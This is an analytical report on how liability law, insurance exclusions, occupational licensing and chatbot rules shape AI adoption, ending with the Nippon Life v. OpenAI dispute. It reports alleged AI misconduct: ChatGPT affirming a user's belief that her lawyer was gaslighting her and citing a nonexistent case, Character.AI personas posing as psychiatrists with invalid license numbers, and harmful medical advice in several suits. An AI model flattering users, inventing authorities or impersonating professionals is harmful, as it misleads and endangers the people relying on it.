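The new regime will start unevenly. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the Product Liability Directive into national law, and five countries had made no publicly known progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Older AI products may soon lose their exemption, though, because a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability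 Directive* (2026).

### Colorado's limit on shifting the loss

The Colorado General Assembly chose a narrower rule in *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the state's earlier AI law and applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. The rule covers liability for discrimination in areas such as hiring, housing, lending and insurance when an automated system materially influenced the decision, so it would not apply to the house fire.

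Suppose a landlord uses a scoring tool that unlawfully ranks applicants of one race lower, and a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000. The court divides fault between the landlord and the developer according to how much each contributed. If the developer is 70% at fault, it owes $70,000 and the landlord $30,000. The developer owes nothing under this rule if the landlord used the tool in a way the developer never intended, advertised or agreed to.

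The law also voids contracts that make the developer or the deployer (here, the landlord) pay for the other's own discriminatory acts, so the developer can't win customers by promising to cover the landlord's $30,000. It makes an exception for a developer that gave the required documentation and whose customer misused the tool. The landlord may still buy insurance. Colorado stops contracts from reducing the landlord's share of the loss, *s* in the earlier profit calculation, to zero, which gives the landlord a reason to check the tool before relying on it.

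### How each allocation changes the use of AI

In the home inspection example, suppose that using AI saves the company $30 a house but causes one extra $400,000 fire in every 10,000 houses. The expected harm is $40 a house, which is more than the saving. If the company has to pay for all of the harm, it won't use the AI.

If the developer has to pay instead, it will raise its price by at least $40, and the company still won't use the AI. So who pays first matters less than it seems, as long as the price reflects the risk. But a developer often can't see how carefully each customer checks the output, so it may charge them all the same price. If the average harm across its customers were $25 a house, every company with a $30 saving would buy the AI, including one whose poor checking caused $60 of harm. That company would also have no financial reason to check more carefully.

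The result changes when victims are not fully compensated. If buyers recover only half their losses, the AI adds $20 a house to the company's costs but saves it $30. The company gains $10 a house, while buyers bear the other $20 in losses and in effect subsidize the automation. Victims may go unpaid because they cannot prove fault, the loss is too small to justify a lawsuit, or the defendant has no money.

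Customers can also end up paying when they use AI themselves. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear the resulting losses. Europe's directive would not change that, because it does not cover lost money.

Professionals who risk a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing may avoid AI even when their employer would profit from it, as in the earlier clinic example. A public-sector specialist told Yu and Talwalkar that an algorithm's mistake is harder to explain than a person's. Others may sign off on the AI's work without checking it, especially if errors are rare and the employer expects 40 reports a day. Employers usually pay for their employees' negligence, so the threat of personal liability should matter most to the self-employed and to people who could lose a license.

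There is little direct evidence on how strong these effects are. Europe's directive offers a test because it covers injuries but not purely financial losses. If developer liability slows adoption, companies should delay or restrict products that could hurt people, such as AI fitness coaches, more in Europe than in the United States, but treat budgeting tools about the same in both places. A delay for both would suggest another cause, such as the AI Act or privacy law.

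### When avoiding AI becomes careless

Liability can also push companies toward AI. In 1932, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs carried such radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote in *The T.J. Hooper* that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device, so following its custom is not always a defense.

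If AI finds dangerous wiring more reliably than inspectors do and costs little, an inspection company that refuses to use it may be negligent. A buyer who sues would have to show that AI available at the time of the inspection would have found the fault. The legal pressure to use AI is weaker in professions where courts defer to what competent practitioners usually do, at least until many of them use AI.

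This pressure favors augmentation more than automation. The company can protect itself against both kinds of claim by using AI and keeping the inspector. To prove that keeping the inspector was careless, the buyer would need evidence that human changes made the AI's reports worse, which is much harder to show than the value of a second check. The inspector has another reason to agree with the AI, because overruling a correct warning leaves a damaging record.

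### Why insurers find AI hard to price

Businesses usually insure against rare, expensive mistakes. Insurers can offer this coverage cheaply when claims are independent. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim in a year. The insurer can expect about 100 claims and will very rarely see more than 130, so $13 million would cover the claims in almost any year.

Suppose all 10,000 use the same AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a faulty update that causes a claim at every one of them. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but in a year with a faulty update the insurer owes $1 billion. It has to hold capital for such a year or buy cover from other insurers, and it passes the expense on to its customers. This raises *m*, the insurance loading in the profit calculation, even if the AI makes no more mistakes than people do. Real risks lie between the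 two extremes, because companies use different models and check them differently. An insurer can also limit how many users of one model it covers.

Insurers also struggle to build claims records for AI. Car insurers have decades of crash data, but AI developers may replace a model within months, before insurers have learned how often it causes claims. *ISO Makes AI Excludable*, from the newsletter insuranceintel, adds that it can be unclear which of several vendors caused a failure, and that claims are hard to investigate when nobody has saved the prompts, logs and model version.

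### What the exclusions remove

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered harm involving AI by default if they covered that type of harm. For example, according to the law firm Fenwick, cyber insurance would pay for a data breach involving an AI system. Insurers have begun to add explicit terms about AI, more often to exclude it than to cover it.

The most influential wording comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard forms for much of the industry. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that covers a business when it injures someone or damages their property. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the exclusions apply to generative AI, which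 the forms define as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. The broad form, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. A narrower form, CG 40 48, removes cover only for harms such as defamation.

If the inspection company's policy had the broad form, its insurer might refuse to pay for the fire. The company could argue that software that sorts photographs into "safe" and "dangerous" does not create content. The insurer could reply that the software's answer is a response. The two sides might also dispute the cause of the loss, because the exclusion applies to losses "arising out of" generative AI, and many US courts read that phrase broadly. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) anticipates such disputes. On a broad reading, the company could lose its cover even if the inspector's carelessness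 was the main cause of the fire. The exclusion would then discourage augmentation as well as automation, because keeping a person in the process would not restore the cover.

The insurer W.R. Berkley has its own, wider exclusion, PC 51380. Agent Liability EU's *AI Policy Exclusions*, a guide on an anonymous website, ranks it among the broadest. The exclusion is written for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and the management of employee benefits, so it applies to claims that the ISO forms do not address.

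It is unclear how common these exclusions are. The same guide's claim that most general liability policies sold or renewed in 2026 have or will have one looks too high. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August, a small number in a country with millions of insured businesses. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' wording still did not mention AI. By November, exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

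Even if one policy excludes AI losses, cyber insurance, directors' insurance or cover for technology errors may still pay for some of them, according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026). Those policies help more with a data leak or a shareholder suit than with a house fire.

### What specialist AI policies cover

A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018, for example by backing developers' promises to customers that a system will reach a stated accuracy. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies through the Lloyd's of London market for losses caused by AI that performs worse than expected. If a chatbot answered 95% of questions correctly when the insurer assessed it and later fell to 85%, such a policy could pay for the resulting losses.

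That is narrower than insurance against AI mistakes. A system with 95% accuracy still gets one answer in 20 wrong, and a policy triggered by a decline in performance may not pay for those errors. In the wiring case, the inspection company might have to show that the AI had become less reliable, not just that it had missed one connection.

Armilla has advertised limits of up to $25 million per organization, which would cover one house fire but not a failure that affected thousands of customers. Prices are harder to find, because insurers generally quote each customer after assessing its system. In August 2026, Rosanes found no "admitted" insurer offering a replacement for the excluded cover. Admitted insurers are licensed by the state and generally backed by its guarantee fund. Small businesses usually buy from such insurers, so they may find it hardest to replace the cover they lose.

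### Do exclusions stop companies from using AI?

An exclusion cannot discourage a company that doesn't know about it. In an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that most companies have not bought AI policies and that many have lost the AI cover they had. Kenneally's company wants to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI, so it benefits from concern about the gap in cover. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, also warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

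Even a company that knows its insurance excludes AI may keep using it. Suppose the inspection company has only $100,000 in assets. If it were insured, its premium would eventually reflect the full $40 of expected harm per house, more than the $30 that AI saves. Without cover, the most it can lose in a fire is $100,000, an expected loss of $10 per house, so using AI becomes profitable. The exclusion has moved most of the risk to home buyers. The company's owners might still be cautious, because they would lose the business and its future profits along with the $100,000.

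Earlier exclusions had mixed effects. In 2014, ISO introduced exclusions for data breaches in general liability policies. Businesses kept storing customer data, and a separate market for cyber insurance grew. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers excluded terrorism, which delayed some building projects because lenders would not finance skyscrapers without terrorism coverage. A property industry group counted more than $15 billion of delayed or canceled deals before Congress created a federal backstop in 2002. The group was lobbying for that backstop, so its figure may be high, but the reason for the delays is plausible.

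The difference was that someone other than the business insisted on insurance. AI exclusions are therefore most likely to stop deployment where a lender, a large customer or a licensing board requires proof of cover. An inspection company that works for a national mortgage lender might have to give up the AI or buy a specialist policy, while one that works for individual buyers could keep using it without cover.

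Researchers could use policy renewal dates to measure how large the effect is. The ISO forms became available in January 2026, and Insurance News described that year's renewals as the first real indication of how widely insurers would use them. A company that renewed in January could lose its AI cover almost a year before a similar company that renewed in December, and the renewal month usually has nothing to do with AI. They could compare how quickly the two groups adopted AI, looking separately at companies that must show proof of insurance and those that need not. If only the companies that must show proof slowed down, the exclusions would be stopping deployment where others demand cover and shifting the risk everywhere else.

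## Licenses and other rules that require a human

Some laws require a person to do, watch or sign for the work, however cheap and reliable the AI is. These laws go further than insurance exclusions, which can make AI riskier to use but don't forbid it. Rinehart sorts the laws into five kinds, which preserve very different amounts of human work.

| What the law fixes | Example | What a person still has to do |
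|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Only a licensed surveyor may sell certain maps | All of the reserved work |
| Who must be present | Most US freight trains need a crew of two | Be there, however little there is to do |
| Who decides | A doctor makes the final diagnosis after AI has summarized the evidence | Decide, with as much checking as the doctor chooses |
| Who controls the machine | An airliner needs a pilot and a copilot even when the autopilot is flying | Watch, and take over if something goes wrong |
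| Who bears responsibility | Company officers certify regulatory filings | Sign, and check enough to avoid punishment |

Rinehart considers licensing the strongest of these because a machine cannot qualify for a license on its own. (Bills in Idaho and Iowa would have created licenses for medical AI, but Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) expected neither to pass this year.)

Licensing laws can also stop unlicensed people from using technology to do a profession's work. Michael Jones, a drone photographer in North Carolina, wanted to sell maps that software assembles from aerial photographs. The state's surveying board objected that making such maps counted as surveying, which requires a license. Jones argued that the maps were protected speech, but a federal district court upheld the restriction, and an appeals court agreed in 2024. A company selling AI advice would probably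 make the same argument against a licensing law, since advice is speech.

Rinehart notes that European countries have gone to one-person train crews, which suggests that safe operation doesn't always take two people. But American freight trains are often much longer and cross emptier country, where it helps to have a second person who can walk back and inspect a stopped train. Union contracts in the US also call for two-person crews, so repealing the federal two-person rule might remove few jobs at first.

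A staffing rule can tie the number of workers to the number of machines. Rhode Island requires one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts in operation, according to Rinehart. A store running 12 self-checkouts must have four cashiers, and adding three more machines would require a fifth.

### Protecting a title or reserving the work

*The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes licensing from two weaker kinds of regulation. Certification protects only the job title, and registration requires people to sign up but not to show any qualifications.

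Suppose a state lets anyone plan a kitchen but allows only people who pass an exam to call themselves certified interior designers. A company there can sell kitchen plans made by AI, as long as it doesn't claim that a certified designer made them. If the state licensed the work instead, the company would need a licensed designer to do or supervise it.

A company that relies on a rule weaker than licensing, such as certification or registration, can't be sure the rule will last. Carollo and colleagues traced the regulation of more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. States eventually replaced more than half of their certification and registration rules with licensing requirements, which they seldom repealed.

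### How many workers need a license

About 20% of US workers hold an active license, twice the share who belong to a union, according to official survey figures that Carollo and colleagues cite. The survey counts people who say they have a license, including those who no longer need one for their job, such as a nurse who now sells software. Carollo and colleagues also estimate that licensing laws cover just over 20% of the workforce, based on total employment in the occupations that each state licenses. That total can include people who work under an exemption. Such differences in method may help explain why Hartley and Kleiner give a figure closer to 25%.

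Hartley and Kleiner also compared 44 countries and found that the typical one licenses roughly 25% of its workers, with shares ranging from 14% in Denmark to 42.5% in India. Their surveys focus on the formal sector, so the Indian figure doesn't reliably describe the many people there who work informally. Rich countries also differ a lot. The US licenses a larger share of its workers than France or the United Kingdom but a smaller share than Germany or Japan, according to economist Timothy Taylor's blog, Conversable Economist.

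These figures don't measure how much work the law keeps from AI. A dentist needs a license, but sending out the dentist's bills doesn't require one. A cashier in Rhode Island needs no license, yet the law still requires the store to staff the checkout.

### How a license can encourage automation

A license can bar AI from the work, but it also makes the human worker more expensive. Hartley and Kleiner found that licensed workers earn about 6–19% more than comparable unlicensed workers. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2019) compared states with different licensing rules, such as Minnesota, which licenses dental assistants, and Wisconsin, which does not. They estimate that moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed raises its average wage by 15% and reduces employment in it by 29%.

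In a hypothetical example, hiring a person for a job costs $100 if anyone may do it and $115 if only license holders may, while AI can do it for $105. A business would hire a person if there were no license requirement. The requirement makes AI $10 cheaper than a person, but the same law may forbid the business to use AI.

A business in that position will look for the parts of the job that are not reserved for license holders. If AI saves a licensed worker an hour of paperwork, that hour is now worth 15% more. Customers also have a reason to avoid the profession, and a license often doesn't stop them, because it usually applies to people who do the work for others. Anyone may write their own will with a chatbot's help, for example, though they still need someone else to prescribe antibiotics. Licensing is therefore likely to encourage customers to do the work themselves where the law allows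 it, and to keep the work in the profession where it doesn't.

Doctor shortages add to the incentive to use AI, because a patient who has to wait weeks for an appointment has a reason to ask a chatbot even if the appointment is free. Between 1980 and 2025, the US population over 64 grew by 140%, while first-year places at medical schools that award the MD degree grew by only 34%, according to figures by Gottlieb and Nicholson that Conversable Economist quotes. In 2025 these schools had 2.3 applicants for every place. Doctors also come from osteopathic schools and from abroad, but the US has only 2.7 practicing doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

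Licensing also affects people who lose their jobs to automation elsewhere, because they may need long training before they can enter a licensed occupation. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors deregulation, cites a study which found that reducing license requirements could offset more than 90% of the harm automation does to workers' chances of moving up the income ladder. The study concerned robots, though, and the workers most exposed to language models have different jobs and education from those most exposed to robots.

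### Does licensing protect customers or the profession?

Supporters of licensing argue that customers often can't judge a professional until it is too late. A patient can't easily tell a good surgeon from a bad one before the operation, but an exam at least keeps out people who lack basic knowledge. Critics reply that licensing lets people already in the profession limit competition and raise their pay.

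The blog Conversable Economist notes that the same law can attract support for both reasons. It compares this to the Baptists and bootleggers who favored legal limits on alcohol, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they earned more when legal alcohol was scarce. The blog recommends Janna Johnson's 2026 review, *Occupational Licensing in the United States*, as a starting point on the tradeoffs of licensing.

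Carollo and colleagues found evidence of both motives. States were more likely to license occupations in which mistakes have serious consequences for customers, and licensed them earlier. They were also more likely to regulate an occupation after immigration had increased competition in it. Across nine major occupations, the chance that a state regulated the occupation rose by over 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association. If AI increases competition as immigration once did, professions will probably ask for more protection.

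Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing an occupation reduces its total value to workers and customers by about 12%. Workers bear 70% of the loss, because higher wages make up for only about 60% of the cost of the required training. Customers lose less because they are willing to pay more for a licensed worker, presumably because they expect better service, and this offsets 80% of the increase in price.

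The estimate applies only to occupations that some states license and others don't. Kleiner and Soltas say it provides no evidence about doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. Their model also leaves out harm to third parties and assumes that customers correctly value a worker's training. The evidence that licensing mainly restricts entry is therefore weakest for the professions where people argue most about AI.

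The consumer-protection argument for licensing is a good reason to test AI systems, but a weaker reason to reserve the work for people if an AI passes. A licensing exam tests a person once, usually at the start of a career, whereas a regulator could test an AI system on thousands of past cases before anyone relied on it, and again after each update.

### Illinois's limits on AI therapy

Illinois restricted AI therapy in August 2025. IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), an announcement by the state's licensing department, says the law will protect both patients from "unregulated and unqualified AI products" and the jobs of thousands of therapists. The department worked on the law with lawmakers and the state branch of the National Association of Social Workers. It cited a news report about a therapy chatbot that advised a fictional former addict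 to take "a small hit of meth". Both chambers passed the bill unanimously.

The law prohibits companies from offering therapy by AI. Licensed therapists may use AI for administration and other support, but National Law Review lists four things they may not use it for:

- making independent therapeutic decisions
- communicating directly with clients as part of the therapy
- generating recommendations or treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed and approved
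- detecting emotions or mental states

AI may therefore augment a therapist's work by drafting a treatment plan, if the therapist checks it. But the law bans AI outright from conducting the conversation, even under supervision and however good it becomes.

The law exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials that are not presented as therapy. It may well not apply to someone in Chicago who talks to a general chatbot about a divorce, but it does apply to a company that sells the same conversation as therapy. More people will probably use general chatbots to help themselves, and fewer products will be sold as therapists.

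The effect on companies also depends on how the state counts violations. The maximum fine is $10,000. A therapy app that charges $20 a month and has 5,000 users in Illinois takes in $1.2 million a year there, so one fine would hardly matter, but a fine for every session would force it to leave the state.

Other states have copied parts of the law. Colorado and Maine adopted similar limits on therapists in 2026, according to Manatt Health, and Colorado also prohibits insurers from paying for psychotherapy delivered by AI. Vermont's law seems less restrictive. It lets mental health professionals use AI tools that comply with privacy law, including software they prescribe, if they review and approve the services. If therapists in Vermont soon hand much more of their work to AI than therapists in Maine do, the difference in the law would be a plausible reason.

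### New York's chatbot bill

New York's Senate Bill 7263 would originally have reserved some work for licensed professionals, but it was changed to protect professional titles instead. The original version would have barred companies from letting chatbots give "substantive" advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it, and would have let private individuals sue (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). A company could have broken the rule if its chatbot explained how to fight an eviction, even if the chatbot had identified itself as software.

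The bill's sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, described a narrower purpose in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), where she argued that a chatbot that invents a medical license should face the same standard as a person who impersonates a doctor. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) accepted that goal but objected that the text reached "far beyond impersonation". A New York State Bar Association committee supported the bill but warned in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026) that covering fields as different as optometry and interior design could discourage legitimate uses of AI. The committee asked lawmakers to proceed profession by profession, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights are most at stake.

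Senators rewrote the bill in May 2026. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263-A* (2025) would bar a company from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would be no defense, but the company would not be liable if a user deliberately got around its safeguards. The attorney general, rather than private individuals, would enforce the rule and could seek up to $15,000 a day. The eviction advice would probably be lawful under this version, as long as the chatbot did not pose as a lawyer.

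The bill has not become law. It went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, and LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists no floor vote. The legislature adjourned that week, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). In August, Gonzalez introduced a nearly identical bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10675* (2026), which adds teachers to the protected professions.

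### Who may refuse an insurance claim

The Washington law on prior authorization, described at the start, is one of seven listed in Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). The laws' wording varies a good deal, and so the amount of human work they require does too. The table compares four of these laws with one that Texas passed earlier.

| State | Rule |
|---|---|
| Georgia | A coverage decision may not rest solely on AI |
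| Iowa | AI may do the first review of a request, but may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading it |
| Illinois | A person must make or review every decision to move a claim to a lower-paid billing code |
| Utah | The reviewer of an adverse decision must use independent medical judgment |
| Texas | An automated system may not make an adverse decision, even in part |

An insurer in Georgia might comply by having an employee glance at the software's proposal and sign it. The Texas rule is much stricter. The American Medical Association quotes it as forbidding an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", though the system may still do administrative work. It is less clear whether software that drafts a refusal for a doctor has partly made the decision.

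An Oklahoma bill required qualified people to review each decision, but Mondaq points out that it neither required them to use independent judgment nor barred them from relying on the AI's output. Such reviews can be very short. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help refuse more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A required review that fast, like the signature in the scan example, does almost nothing to slow automation.

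### Suits over unlicensed medical practice

States can also apply older licensing laws to chatbots. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users create characters and talk to them. Investigators found characters that claimed to be psychiatrists, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*. One gave an invalid Pennsylvania license number. It also said an assessment was within its remit "as a Doctor", National Law Review reports.

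Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone without a license to pose as a doctor, so the state does not have to show that the advice hurt a patient. If the state wins on that ground alone, the company could comply by blocking characters that claim to have a license. But the state also asks the court to stop the chatbots "from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery", according to Fortune (2026), and an order that broad might cover the advice as well as the claim to be a doctor. No court had ruled on the claim when Manatt Health reviewed it in the middle of the year.

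Private suits against OpenAI focus on the advice ChatGPT gave. A Florida pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay seeking care, which ended in a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) describes another plaintiff's similar claim about mental health advice.

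In a case reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, which they argue amounted to practicing medicine. The insurer Nippon Life makes a similar claim about legal advice in a suit described in the next section.

Even if a court finds that a chatbot practiced without a license, the plaintiff may have to prove that the advice was careless. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient became paralyzed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no license to practice medicine. New York's highest court held that the missing license was not itself evidence of negligence. New York's legislature later changed that rule for medicine, but the California courts hearing the pastor's case and the epilepsy case will apply their own state's law.

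If courts accept that giving personal treatment advice counts as practicing medicine, OpenAI and its competitors would have a strong reason to make their chatbots refuse to give it. Patients would then lose one of the easiest ways to avoid paying or waiting for a doctor. If courts accept only Pennsylvania's narrower argument about false credentials, a chatbot could give the same advice as long as it did not claim to be a doctor.

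## Legal services: licensed lawyers and people using AI for themselves

People may write their own wills, and those with a legal dispute may usually go to court without a lawyer. AI has made it much easier to use this long-standing right to represent oneself.

### What the license reserves

US states let only licensed lawyers practice law, and many define the practice broadly. In Illinois it includes preparing court papers and giving "all advice to clients" on legal matters, according to rulings that the insurer Nippon Life (2026) cites in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Anyone who does this work for someone else without a license commits unauthorized practice. Kalish explains in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026) that an unlicensed friend who gave the advice ChatGPT allegedly gave in that case would have broken the rule.

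A 1789 law established the right to represent oneself in federal civil cases, as Shah and Levy note in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026). A person who files their own complaint drafted by ChatGPT needs no law license because they are representing only themselves. Nippon Life's suit concerns whether OpenAI needs one.

Companies get less from this exception because federal courts require a corporation to appear through a lawyer. A company may draft its own contracts with AI, but it can't use AI to replace the lawyer who files its lawsuit.

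### More people are suing without a lawyer

For nearly two decades, between 9.5% and 12.1% of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, involved someone without a lawyer. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, the year ChatGPT appeared. It then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025, as Zhang, Esposito and Yang report in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). All three work for micro1, which produces some of the legal AI benchmarks their paper cites, but the court figures come from public records.

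Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with prisoners' cases in the same 89 federal districts to separate the effect of AI from that of changes in the courts. A new filing fee or a courthouse backlog should affect both groups, but prisoners generally have little access to chatbots. Between fiscal 2022 and 2025, self-representation outside prison rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to the prisoner cases.

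Prisoners are an imperfect comparison group. Their rate of self-representation had been falling by about 0.2 points a year since well before ChatGPT, which widens the measured gap. Adjusting for this trend reduces the estimate to 5.7 points. About 90% of prisoner cases already involved someone without a lawyer, so that share had little room to rise. The comparison also doesn't account for changes that affect only people outside prison, such as rising household debt.

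Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critique of Shah and Levy's paper, emphasizes an alternative explanation, which is that people who fall behind on their bills get sued and can't afford a lawyer. But those people would be defendants, and Shah and Levy found that nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from an average of 4,650 a year before ChatGPT to 3,896 in 2025, while cases in which only the plaintiff lacked one roughly doubled to 39,167.

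Another explanation in the critique is harder to dismiss. In 2025 the federal government cut back its enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which could have left more people to sue for themselves. Most of the increase that Zhang and colleagues measured came that year, but ChatGPT use also grew most that year, so the timing fits both explanations.

The types of case give some support to AI as an explanation. The figures below, also from Zhang and colleagues, show how often the plaintiff had no lawyer.

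| Type of case | Average, 2010–2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 26.1% | 38.5% |
| Other federal statutes | 11.2% | 21.5% |
| Contract | 4.2% | 6.7% |
| Intellectual property | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Social Security | 6.4% | 4.0% |

Self-representation rose most where a plaintiff has to write a detailed complaint but may not need much technical expertise. It fell in Social Security cases, where the law caps representatives' fees and most people have help. Filings did not increase in California's small-claims courts, which use a one-page form and generally exclude lawyers. One would expect this pattern if AI mainly makes drafting easier, although weaker civil rights enforcement could also explain the largest rise.

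### How many complaints AI writes

Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on 200 randomly chosen federal complaints from each year. It flagged 1.0% of those from 2023, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. Because the samples are small, the true figure for 2026 could plausibly be between about 13% and 24%. Kalish says two studies found AI-flagged writing in over 18% of self-represented filings, but Shah and Levy's sample also includes complaints written by lawyers.

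*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined only complaints filed by people without lawyers in civil rights and other statutory cases. It scored each complaint on how uniform its sentences were, how varied its vocabulary was and how often it used words typical of AI. Some human writing also scores high, so the study subtracted the share of complaints that scored high before ChatGPT. This gave an estimate that AI drafted 13.9% of the complaints not written on a court form. The method misses people who used AI for research or rewrote its draft.

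Georgetown Law rightly objects that detectors often mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI output. But non-native speakers also filed complaints before ChatGPT, and Shah and Levy's detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from those years. The increase is therefore probably real, though the exact level is uncertain.

### New cases or lost clients

Economists call it self-provision when a person uses AI instead of hiring a lawyer. Self-provision can grow without reducing lawyers' work, because some of these people would otherwise have done nothing. Zhang and colleagues model the choice between hiring a lawyer, filing alone and dropping the matter.

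Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person filing alone wins 30% of the time and spends $3,000 worth of effort on drafting. Filing alone is the best choice for claims worth between $10,000 and about $23,300. People drop smaller claims and hire a lawyer for larger ones.

If AI cuts the drafting effort to $600, the range widens to between $2,000 and about $31,300. Lawyers lose clients whose claims are worth between $23,300 and about $31,300. Claims between $2,000 and $10,000 are new cases that no lawyer would have handled, so AI doesn't automate anyone's paid work there.

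The available figures suggest that new cases are a larger effect than people giving up their lawyers. In the 89 districts, cases in which everyone had a lawyer rose from 169,308 in fiscal 2022 to 205,232 in 2025, though this was 3% below the 2019 level. Household spending on legal services, adjusted for inflation, was 12.1% above its pre-pandemic trend in 2025. But most of that gap had opened by 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and national totals can't show how many individuals gave up their lawyers.

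Cohen-Sasson found that AI-flagged complaints cited more legal authorities than others, yet courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases and 8.4% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. AI may have made the complaints worse, or it may have encouraged people to file weaker claims. Many recent cases were still pending.

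When people use AI instead of hiring a lawyer, some of the work falls on courts and opponents. By the second quarter of 2025, cases involving people without lawyers generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT, according to Shah and Levy. Companies sued by these people still have to pay lawyers to respond, so people using AI for themselves can create work for lawyers.

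### Law firms and clients that forbid AI

Revenue at the largest law firms is also growing. Zhang and colleagues report that the 100 highest-earning US firms took in 13% more in 2025 than the year before. Billable hours at 50 of those firms rose by only 0.1%, while their hourly rates rose by about 9%. Midsize firms, which charge less, billed roughly 5% more hours in the second half of the year.

Zhang and colleagues model one way AI could contribute to this pattern. In their model, clients decide for each matter whether their lawyers may use AI. The benefit of allowing it is fixed, but the expected loss from an error or a leak grows with the value at stake. If AI saves a client $20,000 and the expected loss is 1% of the matter's value, the client will allow AI on matters worth up to $2 million and forbid it on larger ones.

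Cheaper firms can then use AI to win business on matters where clients allow it. The expensive firms handle less work overall, but a larger share of it is high-value work, for which clients care less about price, so these firms can raise their rates. This further assumes that the clients who forbid AI are also the least sensitive to price.

The data do not test this model, because they don't show which clients allowed AI on which matters. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that clients were moving work to cheaper firms long before generative AI. Average rates can also rise simply because routine work leaves and expensive work remains. If clients' bans do matter, they keep AI out of some work as a license does, but a client can lift its own ban as soon as it trusts the tool.

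### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre had a disability claim against Nippon Life, which insured her employer's staff. She settled it in January 2024, gave up all further claims and agreed to a permanent dismissal of her lawsuit. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her she couldn't.

According to the complaint, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT agreed that he was, and she fired her lawyers. ChatGPT then drafted a motion to reopen the case, which a judge rejected in February 2025. By Nippon Life's count, she filed 21 more motions in that case, then 44 motions and similar papers in a second one. One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*, a decision that does not exist. When asked about it later, ChatGPT summarized the same invented case.

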